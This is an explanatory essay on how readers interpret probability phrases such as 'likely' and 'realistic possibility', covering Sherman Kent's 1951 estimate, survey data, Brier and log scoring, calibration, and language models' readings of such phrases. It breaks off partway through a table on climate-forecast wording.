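# Probability words in statements about AI risk, and how to score them

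## Background on probability words, forecasts and scores

A probability phrase, such as "likely", "a real possibility" or "very low but not negligible", states a likelihood without a number. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use such phrases, and their readers attach very different numbers to them. The classic account of this problem is by Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which reviewed the US intelligence agencies' joint forecasts before they reached the government.

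### The "serious possibility" of 1951

Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Stalin in 1948, and by early 1951 Washington wanted to know whether the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies would invade the country. US intelligence agencies answered on 20 March in a National Intelligence Estimate, whose conclusion the CIA later reprinted in a briefing paper, *Yugoslavia*. The agencies described several ways the Kremlin might weigh the risks and admitted that they could not tell which course it would take. They then wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

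A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, written for the CIA's internal journal. The disagreement inside the Board seems to have troubled him more than the chairman's misunderstanding, since this was the office's twenty-ninth estimate and the earlier ones might have rested on the same false agreement.

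The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29*, a follow-up dated 4 May 1951, reported that the Soviet allies had become better able to attack with little warning. It said recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the March conclusion, but it repeated the phrase "serious possibility" and again gave no odds. An official who had taken the phrase to mean 20% in March could not work out what number the added emphasis implied in May.

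### Kent's chart and the officers' test

Kent and another member of the Board, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up two rules. One was to use "possible" only for things that are neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence doesn't support giving any odds, and never to put "serious", "distinct" or "just" in front of it.

For everything else they wanted a fixed scale. Their first attempt started from eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They dropped it because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them anyway. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

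| Phrase | Central probability | Margin | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The scale doesn't cover probabilities between 12% and 20%. This gap matters little for forecasts of invasions, but it matters more for forecasts of disasters that people think improbable. Kent saw that the terms for low probabilities could mislead. He warned readers that if analysts called it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they still meant there was roughly a one-in-four chance that he would. In a footnote, he added that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that a writer who calls it "improbable"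 will probably sound far more dismissive than he means to.

Kent never got the chart adopted. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on uncertain human affairs can convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions give language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. Kent granted this, adding, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The chart was also hard to enforce, because no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written in was not allowed. Similar tables, called yardsticks, later became official, including NATO's.

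The same issue of the journal included some evidence for his complaint. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Nine in ten analysts put "probably" within ten percentage points of 75%, while answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%.

The chart that most people now associate with Kent comes from a different test, published in 1977. NATO intelligence analysts showed 23 military officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, a series of sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", which differed only in the probability phrase. For each sentence, the officers wrote down the percentage they understood the phrase to mean, called a reading from here on. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, reprinted the chart, which shows each officer's reading as a dot, in *Psychology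 of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer observes that they broadly agreed on "better than even" but that their readings of most other phrases varied widely.

Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, credit the officers' test to Kent, a common mistake. Heuer also notes that the ranges shaded on the chart as Kent's differ slightly from those in the essay. With only 23 officers, the chart is better as an illustration than as a measurement, though later and larger studies have found the same kind of spread.

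Heuer gives another example of such a disagreement going unnoticed. An analyst had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, he said about 30%. A colleague who had helped him write the article said about 80%, and until then both had believed they agreed.

### What a complete forecast contains

The Board's 1951 sentence named an event and a date, but a complete forecast also needs a probability and a way to determine the outcome.

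It can be hard to decide whether a forecast event happened. The title of the 1951 estimate referred to an "invasion" of Yugoslavia, and its conclusion referred to an "attack". There was no invasion, but there were thousands of incidents on Yugoslavia's borders in those years, and by 1953 raids from the Soviet side had killed 27 Yugoslav security personnel. Forecasters need rules written in advance to decide whether such a raid counts as an attack, and they call a decision made under those rules the resolution of the question. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gives examples of such rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. One sample question is whether North Korea will conduct a missile test before 1 January 2025, with a deadline of midnight Pacific Time. The organisers use credible public reporting to decide the answer unless the question names another source, and they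 may void a question whose outcome remains in serious dispute.

A probability means little without a date. Heuer's example is an event with a 5% chance of happening in any one month. He adds up the months to get a 60% chance over a year, but if the months are independent, the correct figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. By either figure, an event that is unlikely in any one month is about as likely as not to happen within a year.

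The probability of an event that happens once or never, such as an invasion in 1951, expresses a degree of belief, because we can't repeat the year and count how often the invasion happens. One way to measure that belief is to imagine a choice between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. A person who has no preference when 70 of the balls are red gives the event a 70% chance.

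### The Brier score and the log score

A score turns a probability and an outcome into one number. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

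Published Brier scores use more than one scale. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so the successful 70% forecast scores 0.18. The mathematician Niall MacKay, in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), halves that sum and puts a minus sign in front, so that higher scores are better. Two people's scores can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

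The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 70% forecast, it is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
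| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Simpler rules can reward dishonesty. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, gives the example of a rule that scores people by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who truthfully answers 17% averages 0.72, while someone who exaggerates and answers 5% gets a better average of 0.80.

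A line of algebra shows why it does not pay under the Brier score. A forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive would worsen it to 0.25.

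The Brier and log scores diverge for forecasts near 0% and 100%. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. MacKay notes that some people see this as a defect of the log score, and compares it to what happens to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome. If the disaster does not happen, each score is almost the same for the 1% and 0.1% forecasts.

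The 1951 sentence gave no number, and three of the people who endorsed it get very different Brier scores if "attack" is taken to mean an invasion. The Board member who meant 20% scores 0.04, Kent with his 65% scores 0.42, and the member who meant 80% scores 0.64. To score the sentence itself, a judge would first have to choose a band, the range of probabilities that the phrase can fairly be taken to mean.

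### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% probability, about 30% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, so a single event that was given 70% and didn't happen does not show that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

To measure calibration, MacKay sorts forecasts into bins, such as everything between 20% and 40%, and compares each bin's forecast with the share of its events that came true. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) similarly defines a calibration score as the average gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast.

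Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. *Calibration in Context* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination (how well the forecasts tell one case from another) by splitting the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the events. The rain forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so the average Brier score is 0.09, the uncertainty of rain there. A skilled forecaster of evenly matched football games might do much worse than 0.09. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores on different sets of events.

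### Terms for forecasts about AI

Many AI forecasts are about when AI will reach some milestone. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over that date. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, and the modal year is the most probable year. The two can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give 2030 an 8% chance, more than any other year, and still not reach a cumulative 50% until 2038. Someone who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive has no median year.

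One common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Writers define AGI differently, so nobody can resolve a forecast about it without knowing the definition its author used. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, prefers the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, regardless of its abilities.

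P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often quote it without giving a date or defining "comparable", though a complete forecast needs both. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of accuracy on questions about world events. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year research project that later gave rise to Good Judgment Open.

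Readers, writers and scorers of likelihood statements about AI face different problems. A reader who sees "a real possibility" of catastrophe has to work out which numbers the writer may have meant. A writer has to find words that leave readers with the intended number. Someone scoring a prediction from the 2010s first has to establish its event, date and probability range, in some cases while the deadline is still years away.

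## How far readers differ over the same phrase

Most surveys of probability phrases since the officers' test of 1977 have been small too. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recalls that the largest open dataset he could find covered just over a hundred people. He built an online quiz to collect more responses, and in 2026 he released the answers of over 5,000 volunteers as the CAPphrase dataset.

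### The quiz and its numbers

Kucharski describes the method in *CAPphrase*, the page that accompanies the data. Each volunteer first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that conveys the higher probability. One pair was a repeat of another, with the phrases in reverse order. Volunteers then entered a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order with no event attached. The survey ended with optional questions about age, education, country and English.

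Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, computed the figures below from the answers of all 5,174 people. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from the mean. The last column gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of readings.

| Phrase | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
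| Almost no chance | 3.9% | 2% | 6.0 | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2% | 5% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| Remote chance | 8.7% | 5% | 9.9 | 1–20% |
| Chances are slight | 13.0% | 10% | 10.2 | 5–25% |
| Improbable | 13.4% | 10% | 11.6 | 1–30% |
| Little chance | 11.7% | 10% | 8.1 | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 20% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 39.7% | 40% | 18.2 | 15–60% |
| May happen | 41.9% | 40% | 17.0 | 20–60% |
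| Might happen | 40.0% | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| About even | 50.0% | 50% | 3.7 | 50–50% |
| Better than even | 58.1% | 60% | 6.8 | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0% | 60% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| Likely | 72.6% | 75% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Probable | 71.4% | 75% | 12.0 | 60–85% |
| Very good chance | 79.2% | 80% | 9.9 | 70–90% |
| Highly likely | 85.3% | 90% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 94.0% | 95% | 5.8 | 90–99% |
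| Will happen | 97.6% | 100% | 6.9 | 91–100% |

The middle ranges for "likely" (60% to 85%) and "unlikely" (5% to 30%) are both 25 points wide. In proportion, though, readers differ far more over "unlikely", because the top of its range is six times the bottom, while the top of the range for "likely" is less than one and a half times the bottom. Readers differ by a factor of twenty over "remote chance". This is a serious problem for warnings about disasters, because someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would multiply the probability by the harm, so a reading twenty times higher justifies spending twenty times as much.

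A few careless answers inflate some of the standard deviations. The mean for "highly unlikely" is almost twice its median, probably because some people misread it as "highly likely". Thimons kept every answer, but Kucharski's analysis drops any that lie more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean. This removes answers above about 59% for "highly unlikely" but none for "might happen" or "realistic possibility", because their cutoffs fall outside the scale. Such misreadings therefore can't explain the wide spread of answers for those two phrases.

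The volunteers also tended to answer in round numbers. More than half of the percentages were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in a 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. Someone who typed 75 for "likely" probably meant roughly three-quarters, so we can learn little about any one reader from differences of a point or two between phrases.

### "Realistic possibility"

"Realistic possibility" has the widest spread. British officials' yardstick defines it as 40 to 50%, but Kucharski notes that the phrase often reaches newspaper headlines, where readers don't see the definition.

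*How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) is an analysis of the open data that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote without human steering. It includes the code, so others can rerun it. Claude found that the middle half of the readings for "realistic possibility" covers 35 percentage points. A quarter of readers put the phrase below 40%, and half put it at 60% or more. That leaves roughly a quarter between 40% and 59%, so the official range can match the readings of about a quarter of people at most.

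Claude guesses that people who take "a realistic possibility" to mean a low probability hear it as a caveat, as in "only a realistic possibility", but nobody asked them. Kent's rule against putting words like "serious" in front of "possible" would have kept such phrases out of official reports.

Seven other phrases in the quiz also appear in the British yardstick. The median reading of "unlikely" was 20%, below the official 25 to 35%, and the median reading of "highly unlikely" was 5%, below the official 10 to 20%. For the other five, including "likely" and "almost certain", the median was exactly at an edge of the official range, so a large share of readers gave numbers outside it.

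### Choosing between two phrases

People who disagree about the numbers still agree about the order. Claude fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 51,740 choices between pairs. The model gives each phrase a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often people choose one phrase over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

Ranking the phrases by strength gives almost the same order as ranking them by median percentage (rank correlation 0.995, where 1 means identical order). The model estimates that 88% of people would rank "could happen" above "unlikely".

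Readers do not consistently rank phrases with similar meanings. "Could happen" ranked above "might happen" in 51% of comparisons. "Likely" ranked above "probable" in 53% of their 473 direct comparisons, a lead that chance alone could easily produce. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, had already found phrases built on "probable" and "likely" to be numerically synonymous. A writer who switches from "probable" in one report to "likely" in the next to signal a change will not get the change across.

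Everyone did both parts of the quiz, so Claude could also compare each person's choices with their own percentages, leaving out pairs that the person had rated equally. The choice matched the percentages 99% of the time when they were more than 40 points apart, but only 73% of the time when they were less than 5 points apart. Careless clicking can explain little of this, because it would have caused mismatches about as often in the pairs more than 40 points apart, where only 1% of choices failed to match. People seem to have a rough range in mind for each phrase, from which they draw a slightly different number each time.

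The repeated pair gave a more direct test. Kucharski said in *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an episode of the BBC radio programme *More or Less*, that people who compared "might happen" with "could happen" twice, a few questions apart, would flip between them "somewhat arbitrarily".

### Who took the quiz

Kucharski used a beta regression, a statistical model for quantities between 0 and 1, to estimate how much a trait such as age shifts a volunteer's answers when the phrase, its position in the list and the other traits stay the same. Americans gave percentages about 1.03 times those of Britons, and people aged 55 to 64 gave percentages about 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. For "likely", which had a mean of 73%, each difference is about two percentage points. On the BBC programme, Kucharski said that people with more degrees tended to give slightly lower numbers. Phrases that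 came later in the list got slightly higher numbers.

Hardin (2026), in a post also titled *How Likely is 'Likely'?*, found that people who were not fluent in English gave somewhat higher numbers for the low-probability phrases and somewhat lower numbers for the high-probability ones. Only 40 volunteers described themselves as not fluent, too few to say how large the effect is.

The volunteers were not a representative sample of any population, mainly because they had chosen to take a quiz about probability words. Of the 5,174 volunteers, 2,018 lived in the United Kingdom and 1,436 in the United States, 3,993 spoke English as their first language, and about half were between 35 and 54. They were also highly educated, and Thimons suspects that many of them encounter probability language in their work.

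This sample is good evidence that readers disagree. Most respondents share a language, and all cared enough about the subject to answer some thirty questions on it, so the disagreement can't come mainly from inattention or poor English. The sample is also good for comparing phrases, since the same people rated all 19.

We cannot use the quiz to estimate the average reading among the general public, or among ministers and journalists, because its respondents were volunteers. The chance error in the mean for "likely" is only about 0.14 points (10.3 divided by the square root of 5,174), but the error from who volunteers could be many times larger, and another 5,000 volunteers of the same kind would not reduce it. The quiz also presented the phrases outside sentences, and a person who has just given "probable" 70% may place "likely" by comparing the two, which people don't do when reading a report.

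### Averages in earlier studies

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts. Mosteller and Youtz concluded that an agreed list of meanings might be workable.

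They also found a rule of thumb that adding a word like "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. The quiz data, collected more than three decades later, fit the rule well if "highly" works like "very". "Likely" averaged 72.6%, so the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", halfway to 100%, and the volunteers averaged 85.3%. "Unlikely" averaged 19%, so the rule predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and they averaged 9.2%.

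The exception was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) explains that readers in such studies split between numbers near zero and numbers near 50%. Both readings are defensible. Strictly, anything that isn't impossible is possible, including one-in-a-million events, but in conversation people seldom call something possible unless it has a fair chance. The average reading, about 37%, falls between the two groups and represents neither well.

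The averages may be steady partly because the groups were similar. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller found in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* that the medians for 12 expressions were almost the same among physicians, medical students and other health professionals. When they compared seven of these expressions with an earlier study, the order was the same but the numbers differed.

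Patients and members of the public took part in many of the studies that Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed. They found 24 studies, all in English, in which laypeople put numbers on phrases about health risks. For 14 of the terms, enough studies reported enough detail to calculate a pooled average. Here are some of them beside the means from the 2026 quiz:

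| Phrase | Pooled average, health studies | Lowest and highest study average | Range of individual readings | Mean, 2026 quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | – |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% | 19% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | – | – |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% | – |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% | 71% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | – | 73% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% | – |

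For each of the three phrases that appear in both sources, the two averages are within two points of each other, although one source used patients and students reading about illness and the other used internet volunteers reading the phrases without context. This is some reassurance that the quiz's volunteers were not unusual readers.

Words for low probabilities cause the most trouble. On drug labels, the European Commission uses "rare" for a side effect that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. Lay readers on average take it to mean 10%, which is at least a hundred times higher. People apparently read common words for small chances as whole percentages, while experts often use them for risks well below 1%.

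### Three kinds of disagreement

Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation, while Andreadis and colleagues found that readings are "extremely variable". Both are right, because Mosteller and Youtz compared the averages of whole groups, whereas the 0 to 80% range for "rare" describes individuals.

Differences between group averages are mostly small. The British and American volunteers' averages for "likely" differed by about two points, and averages for the most common phrases are similar in studies decades apart. Where a group's average does differ, a writer who knows the audience could correct for it.

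Two British volunteers picked at random would typically differ much more than the average Briton and the average American do. As a rough guide, if readings follow a bell curve, two readers picked at random from the same group will differ on average by about 1.13 times the standard deviation, which is about 12 points for "likely" and 23 points for "realistic possibility". Correcting for the audience cannot remove this spread, because the readers who disagree belong to the same audience.

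The health review's ranges somewhat exaggerate how much readers differ. A range depends only on the lowest and highest answers, so one person who misread the question can stretch it, and it tends to widen as more people answer. Only four of the studies reported ranges. For "unlikely", the middle 80% of the quiz readings ran from 5 to 30%, which is a better guide to how a writer's readers will interpret the word than the review's range of 0 to 85%.

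Inconsistency within one person is harder to measure. The quiz shows that it exists, since people's choices between similar phrases often contradicted their own percentages. Some of the 10-point standard deviation for "likely" must therefore be noise, which would show up as changed answers if the same people took the quiz again a week later. These data can't show how much, because each volunteer gave a percentage for each phrase only once. Even if a reader of an old report asks its author what "likely" meant, the answer may not be the number the author had in mind at the time.

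### Language models as readers

Many people now ask AI chatbots to summarise reports or explain statements. The language models behind these chatbots also assign numbers to probability phrases, and researchers have compared those numbers with the ones people give.

Early language models could barely tell probability phrases apart. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on short descriptions of everyday scenes. Each description came with two versions of a conclusion, one with a phrase that fitted the evidence ("it is certain that a man takes a picture") and one with a phrase that clearly didn't. GPT-2 rated the fitting version as more plausible in 46% of cases, slightly worse than guessing. Two researchers who did the task got 90% right.

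Later models give sensible numbers but don't always match people's. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 17 phrases. They collected 15 answers for each phrase in short contexts and compared them with the readings of 123 people in an earlier survey. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 phrases and GPT-3.5's on 11. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, a news article from the researchers' institute on the final, published study, puts the count at 13 of 17.

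The models agreed with people on "about even" and on near-certainty, and differed most on phrases in between. People read "likely" as about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths, a gap of 15 points between the medians. GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the more capable GPT-4. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between questions in English and Chinese.

The size of the gap depends on which people the models are compared with. The 123 people came from an internet survey, *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), and were mostly undergraduates. Kucharski's much larger group gave "likely" a median of 75% and a mean of 73%. GPT-4's 80% is only five to seven points higher, which is less than the difference between two typical volunteers.

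In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues reported on 19 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. On average the models put the phrases in the same order as people, and they matched people almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases they tended to give higher numbers, with the largest gap for "possible", at about 51% against people's 37%. The models also differed most from one another on that phrase.

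People who read "unlikely" in a model's answer tend to imagine a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. For example, "side effects are unlikely" reassures the reader more than the model's own number would justify.

The human averages in this comparison come from studies done before 1990, and Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's readings may have shifted since. The 2026 quiz allows a partial check. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the old studies, 92 for the quiz volunteers and about 96 for the models. The averages for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84 in the old studies, 85 for the volunteers and 91 for the models. A change in human readings could therefore explain some of the gap between people and models for the first pair, but hardly any for the second.

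A single model can also be inconsistent, and Petridis and colleagues measured by how much. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase to match it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. A model that answered 50 every time would miss the original number by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four of the smaller models missed by more than 25. Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers vary less from one attempt to the next, but for "possible" it made the numbers from several of the leading models vary more.

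These tests used phrases with little or no context. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, reports that when a phrase describes what another speaker thinks, models give it a higher number if they treat the speaker's statement as true than if they treat it as false. People do this too, but much less. A model asked what a forecaster meant by "likely" may therefore give a number that partly reflects its own view of the forecast.

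A further mismatch arises when models write the phrases themselves. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled average human readings for 115 phrases from earlier research. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions in subjects such as maths and medicine and add phrases expressing how sure they were. They used the human readings to convert these phrases to numbers, and checked whether low numbers went with wrong answers. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems, they did worse than chance.

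## How severity, wording and topic change what a phrase conveys

Kucharski's volunteers rated probability phrases with no event attached. In a real statement the phrase describes an event, such as rain, a side effect or human extinction, and the probability readers infer depends partly on that event. A dictionary that gives each phrase one fixed number would therefore misstate many readers' interpretations even if it got each phrase's average right. A phrase can also convey a recommendation or hint that experts disagree.

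### How bad the event is

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability their doctor had in mind when using the same phrases, such as "slight chance", for conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. According to Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people at first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, apparently because they assumed that serious illnesses are rarer. When Weber and Hilton then told them that the conditions were equally common, the numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

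Psychologists call this rise the severity bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, lists Harris and Corner (2011) among the later studies that found the bias when the events were equally common.

Weber and Hilton suggested that worry draws people's attention to higher probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, proposed instead that readers interpret the phrase as tact. A doctor who is sure that a patient will go deaf may still say "possibly" to soften the news, and has more reason to do so when the news is worse.

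They tested this on 810 French adults, who imagined their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. People rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the best-matching percentages.

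| Condition | Readers who thought the doctor unsure | Readers who thought the doctor tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. This difference accounts for the whole gap between the average probabilities people gave for the two conditions. If only 17% had taken "possibly deaf" as tact, the average for deafness would have been about 58%. But people answered the question about tact after rating the probabilities, so some may have chosen tact to explain a high rating they had already given.

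### How common readers think the event is

The base rate of an event, meaning how often it happens in general, affects what probability people take a phrase to mean. People take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know London is wetter.

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports two experiments on how an event's base rate changes the way people interpret a probability phrase. In one, professional weather forecasters interpreted phrases about medical situations. In the other, students interpreted matched forecasts that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the events. Base rates strongly affected how people read "possible" and phrases for higher probabilities, but had much less effect on phrases for low probabilities, such as "rarely".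 The students' readings seemed to be some kind of average of the phrase's own meaning and the base rate.

Even an exact number does not prevent this. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment by Windschitl and Weber, who told people a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some people believed the traveller was going to Calcutta, and others believed the destination was Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to describe the 30% with phrases like "somewhat unlikely", and the Honolulu group with phrases like "quite unlikely". When the researchers later asked for the number, the Calcutta group remembered a higher one.

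### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but lead readers to think about different things. Psychologists call this directionality and test for it by asking people to finish a sentence. Most people complete "There is a chance of flood, because…" with a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" with a reason against one.

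The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on how such negative phrases affect readers. In the first two, participants gave a number for a phrase and chose a reason to complete a flood forecast. They also imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist used the phrase about a 3°C temperature rise, and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they picked the amount on a chart of projected sea-level rise that best fitted the phrase.

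| Phrase | Average reading | Chose a reason against the event | Thought the scientist agreed / disagreed | Picked an amount outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (301 people)** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 15% / 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 28% / 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 43% | 25% / 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 34% / 22% | 23% |
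| **Second experiment (481 people)** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 24% | 97% | 22% / 48% | 60% |
| A small possibility | 19% | 20% | 47% / 22% | 11% |

In the second experiment, readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", yet nearly everyone who read "unlikely" thought of reasons why the event would not happen. A writer who checked only the numbers would conclude that "unlikely" was the stronger warning.

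The last column shows that many people use "unlikely" for amounts that no model predicts. More of these people thought that the scientist disagreed with colleagues (46%, against 30% of those who picked an amount that some model predicted). People who answered every question about the chart correctly picked amounts outside the predictions just as often, so misreading the chart doesn't explain the choice. Two supplementary experiments with more phrases gave similar results.

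The third experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines, because a televised discussion may lead people to expect an argument. For a headline about Australian temperatures, the 414 participants thought that "a small possibility" had better evidence behind it than "it is unlikely", and that more scientists would agree with it. The difference in agreement was large, at 1.17 standard deviations. For a headline about rainfall in Africa, the difference in agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the difference in perceived evidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

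The fourth experiment reversed the statement. Its 497 participants thought "likely" statements, such as that temperatures would rise by less than 2°C, had more scientific agreement and better evidence behind them than the equivalent "unlikely" ones. This held after Juanchich and colleagues controlled for participants' beliefs about climate change.

The fifth experiment named the IPCC as the source, because readers might expect a panel that summarises agreed science to be free of dissent. Each of the 802 participants read one of four versions of a forecast about global warming reaching 3°C.

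| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Said the wording draws attention to 3°C being reached | Concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
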